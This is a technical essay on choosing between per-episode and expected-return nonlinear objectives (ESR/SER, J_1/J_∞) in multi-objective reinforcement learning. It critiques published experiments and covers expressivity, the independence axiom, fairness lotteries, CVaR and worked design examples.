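In a maze with three goals, ESR-IQL scored higher than AETDICE on ESR (7.20 to 6.79) and almost matched it at α = ½ (12.03 to 12.04). AETDICE scored highest on SER, with 12.81 against 12.27 for the best OptiDICE policy. AETDICE's SER-trained policy also had the highest plain total of the three rewards, 214 against at most 203 for OptiDICE. Because OptiDICE is designed to maximise such totals, this baseline may have been poorly tuned for the maze.

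The main test of a combined goal uses a simulated four-legged robot with two objectives, one for movement in each direction. F is exp(R/50) for each objective, which rewards specialising within a trial, and G is the sum of the logarithms, which rewards balance across trials. Here are the average expected utilities over five seeds on the expert dataset. The last row is calculated from the published averages.

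| Policy | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptiDICE, equal weights | 585 | 794 | 13.05 |
| FairDICE | 617 | 748 | 13.04 |
| ESR-IQL, equal weights | 86 | 2,401 | 12.23 |
| AETDICE | 817 | 1,083 | 13.69 |
| Fair coin between two ESR-IQL policies | 691 | 1,364 | 13.76 |

AETDICE clearly beat each individual baseline policy, and in 100 test runs each trial went in one direction while the set of trials covered both. But choosing by coin toss between ESR-IQL trained for direction 1 and ESR-IQL trained with equal weights would do slightly better. On the lower-quality dataset for the same robot, a coin toss between the two single-direction ESR-IQL policies would score 13.65, compared with 12.96 for AETDICE. Similar mixtures of two baselines would also beat AETDICE's average on both datasets for a walking robot. Kim and colleagues write that achieving this behaviour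 with a linear G would require tuning the weights, but they didn't test mixtures. The experiments show that AETDICE can optimise a combined goal in one training run, but they don't show that the goal needs a new algorithm.

Another experiment on the walking robot used a utility that rewards speed relative to effort. When this utility strongly emphasized saving effort, the robot fell in 21.3% of episodes. Adding a utility for staying upright cut this to 1.7% and raised the efficiency score from 0.87 to 0.95, so training on efficiency alone had not found the most efficient policy.

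Offline methods that use accrued returns also need data covering the combinations of state and accrued return that a good policy would encounter. Kim and colleagues measured this on a small grid with three nonlinear objectives. Thirty random trials covered 32% of the reachable combinations, and the learned policy closed 68% of the gap between random behaviour and the optimum. The environment's transitions don't depend on the accrued return, so each recorded step remains valid when paired with a different accrued return. Adding copies of the steps with different accrued returns raised coverage to 74%, and the learned policy then closed 80% of the gap.

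### Three timescales in one problem

Mertens and colleagues argue that many real goals involve several timescales. In their example, three employees at a company share three tasks that expose them to toxic substances. One large dose can cause immediate harm, a month of moderate doses can cause a different kind of harm, and long-run average exposure also matters. These three concerns correspond to per-step scalarisation, ESR and SER, respectively.

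An employee's daily dose is (1 − skill) × toxicity plus random noise, and is never below zero. The skills are 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2, and the toxicities are 70, 25 and 10. An episode lasts 30 days. Each utility is the sum of the three employees' values, so its maximum is 3. For the daily utility, each employee's value follows an S-shaped curve that falls from close to 1 at low doses to close to 0 at high ones, with its midpoint at 25. The monthly and long-run utilities use a similar curve with its midpoint at 400 per month.

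Mertens and colleagues trained one policy for each criterion. They used EUPG for ESR, a version of PPO, a common policy-gradient method, for SER, and a deep Q-network for the daily utility. For the combined goal, they multiplied the three utilities and searched for a policy with an evolutionary algorithm. The ESR policy rotated the employees and kept everyone's monthly dose near 400, but it sometimes exceeded the daily limit. The SER policy protected employees 1 and 2 and exposed employee 3, the least skilled. The policy for the combined goal assigned employee 3 to the most toxic task even more often. The policy for the daily utility seldom switched employees between tasks and mostly assigned them to tasks that suited their skills.

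The study's formulas don't support its conclusion that different timescales call for different policies, as the scores of a few simple rosters show. The calculations leave out the noise, which changes the scores but not their order.

| Roster for the month | Monthly doses | Monthly utility | Product of all three utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees 1, 2, 3 stay on tasks 1, 2, 3 | 525, 300, 240 | 1.92 | 10.9 |
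| Employee 3 always on task 1, employee 1 on task 2, employee 2 on task 3 | 188, 120, 1,680 | 1.98 | 7.9 |
| Everyone at the midpoint | 400, 400, 400 | 1.50 | depends on the daily doses |

The balanced doses from ESR training score only about 1.5 on the utility that this training was meant to maximise. Both fixed rosters score higher, including the one that exposes employee 3. The doses are therefore probably balanced because EUPG hadn't found a good policy, not because of ESR.

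ESR and SER should give almost the same answer here, because thirty days are enough to reproduce nearly any long-run division of work within each month, and the noise mostly averages out. The policy for the combined goal also seems to do poorly on that goal. Always giving employee 3 the most toxic task scores 7.9, while leaving everyone on their starting tasks scores 10.9.

The study used only three seeds and a different algorithm for each criterion, so it can't separate the effect of a criterion from the quality of the training. The unequal treatment comes mainly from the shape of the utility. Once an employee's dose is far above 400, further exposure barely lowers the utility, so the sum is higher when the harm is concentrated on one person. A utility based on the worst-off employee would spread the exposure under any of the criteria.

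Mertens and colleagues are right that the company can't keep everyone below the monthly midpoint, because even the most equal division of work gives each employee an average dose of about 406. They suggest hiring more staff or improving protection, which is good advice under all three criteria.

They also call for new methods for goals with several timescales, but the AET form already covers much of this. The designer can add the daily utility as a fourth reward, include the monthly utility in F, and pass the expected doses to G for the long-run utility. If the combined goal multiplies expected utilities, maximising it is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. The daily and monthly terms are then concave in the expected values, but the long-run term is not, because its curves are S-shaped. Replacing it with a concave penalty on average exposure would make the whole problem a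 concave programme on the augmented states.

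## What can each objective express, and does either break the axioms of expected utility?

A designer can apply a nonlinear function inside the expectation, as in J_1 and ESR, or outside it, as in J_∞ and SER. Each choice can express some goals that the other can't. Applying the function outside breaks one of the standard axioms of expected utility, and economists have argued since the 1960s about whether that is a defect.

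### Inner and outer functions

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of specifying a goal in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, based on which rankings of policies each can produce in a given environment. They compare whole rankings, not just optimal policies, because training often stops short of the optimum, and the objective should still favour the better of two imperfect policies.

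An inner function can take a single discounted return, several returns or the whole trajectory as input. The paper proves that all three versions can express the same rankings. A single return is enough because one number can encode a whole trajectory. Suppose room A pays 0, room B pays 1 and γ = 0.1. The trajectory A, B, B, A has a return of 0.110, whose digits list the rooms in order. A function that decodes the digits can give the trajectory any score. Its output may differ greatly between nearby returns, and Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that computers with finite precision couldn't always tell the returns apart.

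J_1 is narrower than this if F depends only on visit counts, because it then can't express a preference for visiting A before B.

An outer function can take as input several expected returns, the expected occupancy, or the probability distribution over trajectories. These three versions are also equally expressive for stationary policies, but the version with expected returns may need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which would be 1.5 million rewards in the Taxi benchmark.

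Subramani and colleagues conclude that outer functions can express every ranking that inner functions can, and some others too. One of their examples is the goal of making a certain trajectory happen with probability at least 0.5, with no further benefit from a higher probability. If the agent chooses between trajectories x and y, and picks x with probability p, an inner function gives

p·f(x) + (1 − p)·f(y).

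This is linear in p, so it can't rise until p = 0.5 and then stay flat. An outer function can equal 1 when p ≥ 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

An outer function loses this advantage when its only input is one expected return, and each form can then express rankings that the other can't. Even the general outer form can't distinguish policies that differ only in states they never reach, and no real-valued objective can express certain lexicographic rankings, in which any gain in one quantity outweighs every gain in another.

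### When does the outer form cover the inner one?

An outer function that takes the distribution over trajectories can express any objective that an inner function can, because the expected score is a function of that distribution. If the outer function takes the expected occupancy instead, whether it can do so depends on what the occupancy records and which policies the agent may use.

Mutti and colleagues mostly define occupancy over states alone, and under that definition the claim fails even for stationary policies. In the two-room example, tossing one coin to pick a room and staying there, tossing a fresh coin at every step, and alternating between rooms all have the expected occupancy (1/2, 1/2). Their J_1 scores are 0, 0.92 and 1, so J_1 cannot be a function of expected state occupancy.

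Recording actions in the occupancy fixes this for stationary policies, because the occupancy then determines the policy in every state the policy reaches. The policy and the transition probabilities together determine the probability of every trajectory, and therefore J_1.

But the occupancy of state-action pairs doesn't determine J_1 for policies that use the time step or the history. In the hub example, the agent with memory and its memoryless counterpart have the same expected occupancy at every step, but score 1.5 and 1.25 on J_1. Subramani and colleagues point out in an appendix that two history-dependent policies can share an occupancy and still receive different rewards from an objective that tracks history. They conclude that orderings of occupancies can't express such objectives. The same argument rules out real-valued functions of occupancy, a case that the paper's table leaves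 open.

| What the expected occupancy records | Largest class of policies for which it always determines J_1 |
|---|---|
| Time in each state | Not even stationary policies |
| Time in each state-action pair | Stationary |
| Probability of each state-action pair at each step | Markovian |
| Probability of each action after each history | History-dependent |

Even when a suitable outer function exists, it may be hard to optimise. Suppose an agent passes through two different doorways in turn, each leading to room 1 or room 2. Each trial has four steps, and the utility is entropy. Choosing room 1 and then room 2 scores 2 bits, as does the reverse order. Averaging these two policies' state-action occupancies gives the occupancy of an agent that tosses a coin at each doorway. That agent repeats a room half the time, so it averages 1.75 bits. The outer function that reproduces J_1 must therefore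 be lower at this average than at the two maxima, so it isn't concave, even though F is. The designer can't maximise it with the concave programme for J_∞.

Mutti and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the infinite-trials objective is expressive about policy orderings but limited in trajectory orderings, while the finite-trials objective is expressive about trajectories "at the expense of a diminished expressivity on the policy orderings". They are right about trajectories, because J_1 gives every trajectory its own score. But the examples above show that neither objective is more expressive about policies in their setting. J_∞ can rank a coin toss above both of its outcomes, which J_1 can't, while J_1 can separate the three policies in the two-room example that J_∞ treats as equal.

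### The independence axiom

A policy produces a lottery over trajectories, which is the set of possible trajectories with their probabilities. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that, with finitely many outcomes, preferences over lotteries amount to maximising the average of some utility exactly when they satisfy a few axioms. The preferences must rank all lotteries consistently, satisfy a continuity condition, and obey the independence axiom.

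The independence axiom requires that for any lotteries L, M and N, and any probability λ strictly between 0 and 1,

L ≻ M if and only if λL + (1 − λ)N ≻ λM + (1 − λ)N,

where ≻ means "is strictly preferred to" and λL + (1 − λ)N is the lottery that runs L with probability λ and N otherwise. In words, adding the same chance of N to both options shouldn't change which one is better.

J_1 satisfies the axiom because it is linear in the probabilities. Write L(h) for the probability of trajectory h. Then

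J_1(L) = Σ_h L(h) F(d_h),

so mixing in N adds (1 − λ)J_1(N) to both sides and multiplies the original difference by λ. F itself can have any shape. A designer can therefore make J_1 strongly averse to risk without violating the axiom, by choosing a utility that is concave in the return.

J_∞ generally violates the axiom when F is strictly concave. In the two rooms, staying in A and staying in B both have an entropy of 0. Mixing each option equally with staying in A leaves the first at 0 but turns the second into the single coin toss, which scores 1 bit, so the tie becomes a strict preference.

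Violating the axiom can also reverse a preference. In the example with returns (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), SER prefers (4, 4) to (9, 1), since their utilities are log 16 and log 9. Mixing each equally with (1, 9) changes the expected returns to (2.5, 6.5) for (4, 4) and (5, 5) for (9, 1). SER then prefers the mixture containing (9, 1), with utility log 25 against log 16.25.

Subramani and colleagues conclude that, with finitely many possible trajectories, any ranking of lotteries that an inner function can't express must violate the continuity or independence axiom. They suggest that a designer who accepts both axioms may have little to gain from outer functions.

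That argument assumes that the outcome is one trajectory. If a designer sends out 1,000 robots and cares about their pooled record, the outcome is the whole batch. J_1,000 is an average over possible batches, so it satisfies independence for lotteries over batches, and J_∞ approximates it if the robots act independently. If all 1,000 instead follow the same coin toss, the pooled record always has zero entropy, but F(d^π) is still 1 bit because occupancy averaged over the possible tosses is even. J_∞ then approximates J_1,000 poorly and again rewards a coin toss that doesn't improve any outcome.

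### Can a fair lottery be better than its outcomes?

Welfare economists have a similar disagreement about how society should treat risk. In 1955 John Harsanyi derived a form of utilitarianism from expected utility theory. If individuals and society all satisfy the theory's axioms, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

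In 1967 Peter Diamond objected with an example about fairness. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, describe a decision maker who can give one indivisible good to either of two equally deserving people, or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. Harsanyi's theory treats all three options as equally good, but many people prefer the coin because it gives both people a chance. Diamond was willing to accept the axiom for an individual's own choices, but not for society's, because society may also care about how it reaches a decision.

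Harsanyi's side argues that whichever way the coin lands, one person gets the good and the other doesn't, and the decision maker is indifferent between those outcomes. Tossing the coin therefore can't lead to anything better than giving the good to one of them.

Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this describes only who receives the good and leaves out the chances people had. They suggest that chances have diminishing marginal value, so that a 50% chance of getting the good is worth more than half as much as getting it. If so, dividing the chances equally gives the highest total value.

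Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020), in *When Fair Isn’t Fair*, write the two positions as

W(E[U_A], E[U_B]) and E[W(U_A, U_B)],

where U_A and U_B are the utilities of two households and W combines them into a social score. These are SER and ESR with W as the utility function. A strictly concave, symmetric W makes an equal lottery the best choice under the first formula. Under the second, if the households are equally deserving, every lottery between them scores the same.

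Mertens and colleagues list fairness among the reasons for using ESR. They are right about fairness in final outcomes, such as two passenger groups both getting rides on the same day. Diamond's kind of fairness concerns chances before the outcome, so it needs SER.

Diamond's argument also doesn't support J_∞ for every kind of goal. A person may have an interest in getting a fair chance, but a room gains nothing from a chance of being visited. A designer who prefers that an exploring robot choose between rooms by coin toss needs another reason, such as pooling data from many robots.

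### After the coin has landed

Suppose the decision maker tosses the coin and it selects the first person. If a lottery was better than giving the good away directly before the toss, the decision maker seems to have the same reason to toss again now. An agent that maximises J_∞ afresh at each step has this problem too. Once a toss has put it in room A, another toss looks better than staying there.

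But tossing again undermines the original plan. If the agent accepts room B when the coin selects it, but tosses again after room A, its expected occupancy becomes (1/4, 3/4) and the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.81. Bradley and Stefánsson similarly point out that a second toss would leave one of the two people with a three-quarters chance overall and the other with a quarter.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends preferences that violate independence. On this view, someone who has borne a risk should still count it in later choices, even if the bad outcome didn't happen. In room A, the agent should therefore still count the half of trials in which the coin sent it to room B. Staying then scores 1 bit and tossing again scores 0.81, so the agent stays.

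This reply requires giving up what decision theorists call consequentialism, the principle that each choice must depend only on what can still happen. The agent must remember the chances it faced, including branches it can no longer reach. Ding and colleagues' MOSS algorithm does something similar when it includes trials that never reached the current state.

J_1 doesn't have this problem. The agent can replan at a later step without changing its expected score, and it has to remember only its own visits in the current trial to do so.

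In a three-person example from Bradley and Stefánsson, the decision maker can give a good to R or toss a coin to choose between B and G, which slightly reduces the good's value to whoever receives it. Suppose the value falls from 1 to 0.9, and the decision maker scores a plan by the sum of the square roots of the three people's expected benefits. Giving the good to R scores 1. The coin toss gives B and G expected benefits of 0.45 each, so it scores 1.34. Once the coin has landed, giving the good to the selected person scores 0.95, while switching to R scores 1.

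Decision theorists distinguish three ways to handle such a conflict:

- A myopic chooser tosses the coin and then gives the good to R anyway.
- A sophisticated chooser foresees this and gives the good to R at the start.
- A resolute chooser tosses the coin and follows the result.

Only the resolute chooser scores 1.34. In reinforcement learning, the designer can get the same result by fixing the policy before the trial and preventing the agent from replanning. Commitment makes J_∞ consistent in practice, but it doesn't restore the independence axiom, because the designer still prefers the coin to both of its outcomes.

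Bradley and Stefánsson argue that a sophisticated chooser can also keep to the plan if chances have value in themselves, because ignoring the result of the toss would take away the benefit of having had a fair chance. The designer can make this consistent with consequentialism by including past chances in the description of the outcome. But those chances don't appear in the trial's empirical occupancy, so she could no longer write the goal as J_1.

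Both objectives therefore have implications that their critics find hard to believe. Under J_1, a fair lottery between equally good trajectories is worth no more than choosing one of them. Under J_∞, adding the same possibility to two options can change which is better, and an agent must either commit to a plan in advance or remember possibilities that are now past.

In an experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, household A held 10 red lottery tickets, and participants divided 10 blue tickets between A and household B. Most gave all the blue tickets to B, which gave each household a 50% chance of the prize. When participants then learned that the winning ticket was blue, most split the blue tickets equally. This raised A's overall chance to 75%, because A would have won with any red ticket and now also won with half the blue ones.

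About 40% of participants strictly preferred to commit to their first choice, while about 30% preferred to keep the option to change it. But those who tended to switch were more likely to want flexibility. When asked to plan ahead, many chose to split the blue tickets equally if a blue ticket won. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a consistent preference for a simple rule of equal treatment at each decision.

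These results suggest that a designer shouldn't assume that someone who likes a fair lottery wants J_∞ with commitment. Many participants wanted to apply the rule again after learning more, even though this made the original chances unequal. The results describe people's choices, so they don't settle what people should choose.

### Conditional value at risk

Mertens and colleagues also list risk among the reasons for using ESR. A concave utility of the return fits that description, but some common measures of risk fit neither ESR nor SER. One is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return in the worst share α of trials. For a single total return R,

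CVaR_α(R) = sup_b { b − E[(b − R)⁺]/α },

where (x)⁺ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and sup_b means the highest value over all thresholds b.

Suppose an investment returns 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and α = 0.4. Half of the worst 40% of trials return 0 and the other half return 10, so CVaR is 5. The formula gives the same value, because the best threshold is b = 10 and 10 − (0.2 × 10)/0.4 = 5.

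Mutti and colleagues define CVaR differently, as the average of all returns at or below the α-percentile. The two definitions agree for continuous returns, but not always for discrete ones. Here the 40th percentile is 10, so their average includes every outcome and equals the ordinary mean, 8. In finite problems, where returns are always discrete, their CVaR can therefore fail to reflect the risk at all.

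CVaR isn't a function of the expected occupancy, so it isn't a J_∞ objective. If room 1 in the hub example gives a reward of 10 per visit and room 2 gives none, the agent with memory always gets a return of 10. The memoryless agent gets 0, 10 or 20 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Both agents have the same expected occupancy, but with α = 0.4 their CVaRs are 10 and 3.75, respectively.

CVaR isn't a J_1 objective either, because it violates independence. An example is the choice between the investment and a guaranteed return of 4, before and after adding a 20% chance that the market closes and both options return nothing.

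| Option | CVaR, market open | CVaR, 20% chance of closure |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 with probability 0.8, otherwise 0 | 5 | 1 |

The same added risk reverses the preference and makes the agent's choices inconsistent over time. Before learning whether the market will open, the agent plans to take the guaranteed return. If the market opens and the agent recalculates CVaR, it takes the gamble instead.

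Unlike a strictly concave J_∞, CVaR never favours randomising. For each fixed b, the expression in braces is linear in the probabilities of the returns. CVaR is the maximum of these expressions over b, and a maximum of linear functions is convex, so a mixture of two lotteries can't score above the weighted average of their separate scores.

The formula also shows how to optimise CVaR. With b fixed, the expression is an ordinary single-trial objective with the concave utility u_b(R) = b − (b − R)⁺/α. The designer can set b to each possible return in turn, find the best policy for it, and keep the policy with the highest score. Other values of b are unnecessary because, for any policy, one of the possible returns maximises the expression. Some deterministic policy that tracks the accrued return and the time step is therefore optimal. Keeping b fixed during the trial also prevents the conflict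 over time. In the example, the best plan has b = 4, and after the market opens the agent still prefers the guaranteed return, which has an expected utility of 4 compared with 2 for the alternative.

CVaR is a mixed objective that can be written as G(E[F(R)]), where F lists the shortfalls (b − R)⁺ for every threshold b and G selects the best threshold. But this G is convex, so the concave programme for mixed objectives doesn't apply.

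### The 2023 risk-averse experiment

Mutti and colleagues tested a risk-averse agent that had five steps to choose between a safe state with reward 1 and a risky state with reward 10, where it could fall into a penalty state with reward 0. The utility was F(d) = CVaR_α[r · d] with α = 0.4. They report that the policy for J_1 performed significantly better than the policy for J_∞ over 1,000 runs.

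Taken literally, this utility is an ordinary reward, F(d) = r · d, and doesn't measure risk. For one fixed occupancy d, the return r · d is a single number c, and the CVaR of a constant is that constant. In the formula, b − (b − c)⁺/α rises until b = c and then falls, so its highest value is c. J_1 and J_∞ are therefore always equal for this utility. Mutti and colleagues list CVaR among the objectives for which the number of trials matters, but the proposition they cite for the proof doesn't include CVaR.

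If the experiment computed that, the policy for J_∞ must have done worse for some other reason. A likely reason, as in the other two tests, is that the equations describe long-run behavior but the trial was short.

Another interpretation is that they took CVaR over the steps within each trial. Their description of the experiment doesn't say, but the numbers would fit, since 40% of five steps is exactly two. The utility would then be the average of the two lowest rewards in the trial:

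F(d) = sup_b { b − Σ_s d(s)(b − r(s))⁺/α }.

This is a nonlinear function of one trial's occupancy, so the two objectives can differ. It is convex in d, for the same reason that CVaR is convex in the probabilities of returns. By Jensen's inequality, J_1 is therefore at least as high as J_∞, the reverse of the ordering for concave utilities, which the paper assumes unless it says otherwise.

This version measures bad steps within a trial rather than bad trials. Suppose one policy earns 10 at every step in half of its trials and 0 at every step in the rest, while another always earns 1 per step. The first policy's trials score 10 or 0, averaging 5, and the second's always score 1, so J_1 ranks the first policy higher even though it earns nothing half the time. The CVaR of the trial's total return ranks the second policy higher, because it is 5 for that policy and 0 for the first.

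Mutti and colleagues describe the test in financial terms. For an investor with only one trial, the relevant risk is a bad total return. They could have measured this risk by averaging the total returns of the worst 400 of the 1,000 runs for each policy.

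## Which formulation does a designer's goal call for?

Papers on multi-objective reinforcement learning usually base the choice on whether the designer cares about single episodes or their average. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, recommend ESR when the outcome of each episode matters and SER when the average over several episodes does. Mertens and colleagues illustrate ESR with a patient who will undergo a treatment only once and therefore cares about her own result, not the average patient's. Their SER example is a company that processes many video-editing jobs on its servers every day and cares about average power use, throughput and delay. Ding and colleagues also use a patient for ESR, and for SER they describe an employee who drives to work because the car is faster on average, despite rare long delays.

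These examples suggest a shortcut, which is to use ESR for one execution and SER for many. The shortcut often gives the wrong answer.

### Why the number of runs doesn't decide

Suppose a treatment gives half of all patients an outcome of (10, 0) and the other half (0, 10). The first number measures relief, the second measures freedom from side effects, and a patient's utility is the smaller of the two. Another treatment gives everyone (4, 4). The first treatment's average outcome is (5, 5), so it wins under SER by 5 to 4, but every patient who receives it has a utility of 0. Treating a million patients doesn't help. Their total utility is 0 with the first treatment and 4 million with the second. For N patients, the expected average utility is

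E[(1/N) Σ_i u(R_i)] = (1/N) Σ_i E[u(R_i)] = E[u(R)],

which doesn't depend on N. With more patients, the average that the hospital observes gets closer to ESR, not to SER.

The commuter's case is similar. Say the car takes 20 minutes on 95% of days and 120 minutes on the rest, for an average of 25, while the train always takes 30. If only the total time matters, her utility is linear and the car is better under both criteria. But if a two-hour drive makes her miss a meeting, and she minds that as much as an extra 200 minutes of travel, driving is as bad for her as 25 + 0.05 × 200 = 35 minutes of travel a day, and the train is better. Over 200 working days she would miss about ten meetings by car, since missed meetings add up over repeated trips instead of averaging out.

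SER can also be appropriate for a policy that is executed only once, as in Diamond's example, where one coin toss gives two people an equal chance of getting an indivisible good.

Choosing SER because agents interact repeatedly can even defeat the purpose of a utility function. *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) studies agents who either keep their money or invest it in a common pot. The utility raises the payoff from the pot to the power β, and a β below 1 is meant to represent an agent that avoids risk. Orzan and colleagues choose SER because the agents interact repeatedly. Under SER, though, the utility depends only on the expected payoff, so a guaranteed payoff of 4 and an even chance of 0 or 8 have the same utility. With β = ½, both score 2 under SER, while under ESR they score 2 and 1.41. Under SER, β changes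 how the agent trades the common pot against its own money, but it doesn't make the agent averse to risk.

What matters is where the utility is nonlinear. There are three possibilities:

- In each run's outcome. The objective is E[u(R)], however many runs there are.
- In the pooled result of n runs. The objective is E[u(R̄_n)], where R̄_n is their average return.
- In the expectation itself. The objective is u(E[R]), even for a single run.

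The video company could have either of the first two concerns, or neither. If it pays a fixed price per unit of electricity, its utility is linear in power use and the choice of criterion makes no difference. If customers leave after a long delay, its utility is nonlinear in each job's delay. If its electricity contract charges extra above a daily limit, its utility is nonlinear in the day's total power use, and SER is at best an approximation, which works because a day contains many jobs.

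Mertens and colleagues suggest that some companies need both criteria, because average completion time determines the cost of serving customers and a few very long waits lead to bad reviews. If the cost is proportional to time, though, one ESR utility can include both the cost and a penalty for long waits. The company needs a combined objective only if something is also nonlinear in the average, for instance if a few bad reviews do no harm but a hundred drive customers away.

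### Five questions, in order

A designer with a nonlinear utility can work through these questions:

1. **What does the utility score?** Imagine two runs that go wrong in opposite directions, and ask whether they cancel out. Two badly treated patients don't, so their designer needs the single-trial objective, J_1 or ESR. Two lopsided sets of exploration data may. If each step matters separately, an ordinary reward is enough.
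2. **How many runs does someone pool before using the result?** This number is the n in J_n. If the agent remembers earlier runs, the designer can treat the whole sequence as one long run.
3. **Do the pooled runs share random shocks?** If they don't, n is large and the utility is continuous, J_∞ is a good approximation and much easier to optimise. If they do, J_∞ can be badly wrong for any n.
4. **Does a lottery have value in itself?** If people value the chance as well as the result, the goal calls for SER even with one run. The designer then has to accept a violation of the independence axiom and commit to the policy in advance.
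5. **Does one long run mix well?** If a single deployment moves between all the relevant regions many times, the long-run theorem for unichain problems approximately applies, so J_1 and J_∞ nearly agree for the policies that matter and the designer can use the easier one.

The designer also has to decide what counts as a run, because the episodes in the training code may not match the periods that matter to people. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng et al., 2022) gives the example of an assistant that buys groceries for a household whose members like different desserts. A per-episode utility rewards the assistant for balancing the desserts every week if each week is a separate episode, but lets it alternate between them if the episode is a whole year.

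### When runs share a shock

Suppose the video company processes 1,000 jobs a day, each needing 1 or 3 units of energy with equal probability, and pays a penalty if the day's total exceeds 2,200. If the jobs are independent, the total averages 2,000 with a standard deviation of about 32, so the company almost never pays. If instead all customers switch between light and heavy video formats together, the total is either 1,000 or 3,000, and the company pays on half of all days. The expected energy per job is 2 in both cases, so SER assigns them the same value.

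Weak dependence matters too. If each job has variance σ² and any two jobs have correlation ρ, the variance of the average over n jobs is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. With a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation of the daily total rises from 32 to 105, and 1,000 jobs average out no better than 91 independent ones. If the total is roughly normally distributed, the company now pays the penalty on about 3% of days.

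More generally, let Z be the shared shock, and suppose the runs are independent once Z is known. For a continuous utility, as n grows,

J_n → E_Z[F(E[d̂_1 | Z])].

For a concave F, this limit is at most J_∞. To estimate it, the designer draws one shock, simulates a batch of runs under that shock, scores the pooled batch, and repeats with new shocks. A simulator that draws a new shock for every run would hide any gap between this limit and J_∞.

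Uncertainty about the environment is also a shared shock. The designer may not know whether a floor is slippery, but every robot she sends out will operate on that same floor. The unknown right answer in the two-attempt example had the same effect.

### Collecting exploration data

For exploration, the choice of objective depends mainly on who uses the data. If each robot has to make its own map, the designer should use J_1. If a team trains one model on the data from n robots, she should use J_n.

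Suppose each robot has ten steps and can spend them all in one of two rooms, or visit both and lose two steps in the corridor between them. More data from the same room is worth progressively less, and time in the corridor is worth nothing, so the utility is F(d) = √d(A) + √d(B). Here are the scores for two plans, one in which each robot independently picks a room by coin toss, and one in which every robot spends four steps in each room.

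| Runs pooled | Pick one room by coin toss | Visit both rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 1.41 | 1.26 |

Visiting both rooms scores higher than the coin toss for one or two runs, but lower for three or more. A designer who has one robot but optimises J_∞ loses about 21% of the achievable score. A designer who pools 100 runs but makes every robot visit both rooms loses about 10%, because the robots walk through a corridor for no benefit. If she can assign rooms in advance, two robots are enough to score 1.41.

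### Imitating a demonstrator

Mutti and colleagues argue that a robot trained in simulation to imitate people should be judged on the few runs it gets in the physical world. This argument supports J_1 if the demonstrator behaves much the same way every time, like the expert who splits each day evenly between two rooms.

But suppose the expert tosses a coin each morning and spends the whole day in one room. The expert's average occupancy is still (1/2, 1/2). If the penalty is the squared distance to this average, a robot that copies the expert exactly scores −1/2 under J_1. A robot that alternates between the rooms scores 0, the maximum, although the expert never behaves that way. J_∞ doesn't solve the problem either, because it gives both robots 0.

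Neither objective works here because the target is only the expert's average. The designer needs to compare the distribution of the robot's whole runs with the distribution of the expert's. When the variation comes from something the robot can observe, such as its starting position, a simpler remedy is to use a separate target for each starting position. In the Taxi benchmark, this would replace one average over hundreds of different trips with targets that a single trip might be able to match.

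### Trading or driving once

A trader's strategy either doubles her money or loses 60% of it, with equal probability, and her utility is the logarithm of her final wealth relative to her initial wealth. Not trading gives her a utility of 0. The strategy's J_1 is ½(log 2 + log 0.4) ≈ −0.11, so she shouldn't use it. Maximizing J_∞ would lead her to use it, because her expected final wealth is 1.2 times the initial amount, which makes J_∞ equal to log 1.2 ≈ 0.18.

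The reason isn't that she trades only once, because if a million clients each put their own savings into the strategy, each would also have an expected utility of −0.11. Pooling helps if the bets are independent. An investor who divides her money equally between two independent strategies of this kind has an expected utility of 0.04, so trading becomes worthwhile. If both strategies depend on the same market event, her expected utility is −0.11 again.

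The choice is less clear for driving. Mutti and colleagues write that a self-driving car has to maximise its utility in every trial to keep its passengers safe. J_1 doesn't require this, because it is an average, so better trips can offset a bad one. If a crash ends the trip and always has the same penalty, the designer can represent it with an ordinary reward, and J_1 and J_∞ agree. The choice matters for harms that grow nonlinearly during a trip, such as discomfort from repeated hard braking. A safety standard that must hold on every trip is a constraint, and the designer should state it as one.

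### Sharing a resource among users

Researchers have applied fairness measures in both positions. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, apply one to expected returns. Their measure, the generalised Gini welfare function, sorts the users from worst off to best off and gives worse-off users larger weights:

GGF(v) = Σ_i w_i v_(i), with w_1 > w_2 > … > 0,

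where v_(1) is the return of the worst-off user. Fan and colleagues apply Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the users' returns, to each run. They want to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair in every episode and fair only on average.

They compare two policies for two users. The first picks one of the users at random, with equal chances, and gives that user a return of 1 and the other 0. The second always gives each user slightly less than ½. Here are the scores if the second policy gives each user 0.4 and the Gini weights are 2/3 and 1/3.

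| | One user gets everything, by coin toss | Each user gets 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which someone gets nothing | 100% | 0% |
| Nash welfare of expected returns | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Expected Nash welfare | 0 | 0.4 |
| Gini welfare of expected returns | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Expected Gini welfare | 0.33 | 0.4 |

The coin toss scores higher under both welfare functions when the designer applies them to expected returns, and equal shares score higher when she applies them to each run. In this example, where she applies the function matters more than which function she picks.

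Another example from Fan and colleagues has n users. One of them, chosen at random, gets a return of 1, and then the agent has to give 1 to everyone except one user it chooses. An agent with memory leaves out the user who already has 1, so everyone ends with 1. An agent without memory leaves out the right user with probability at most 1/n. With ten users, if it picks at random, 90% of runs leave one user with nothing and another with 2. Each user's expected return is still 1, so both policies get a perfect score on any welfare function of expected returns. Expected Nash welfare is 1 with memory and 0.1 without it.

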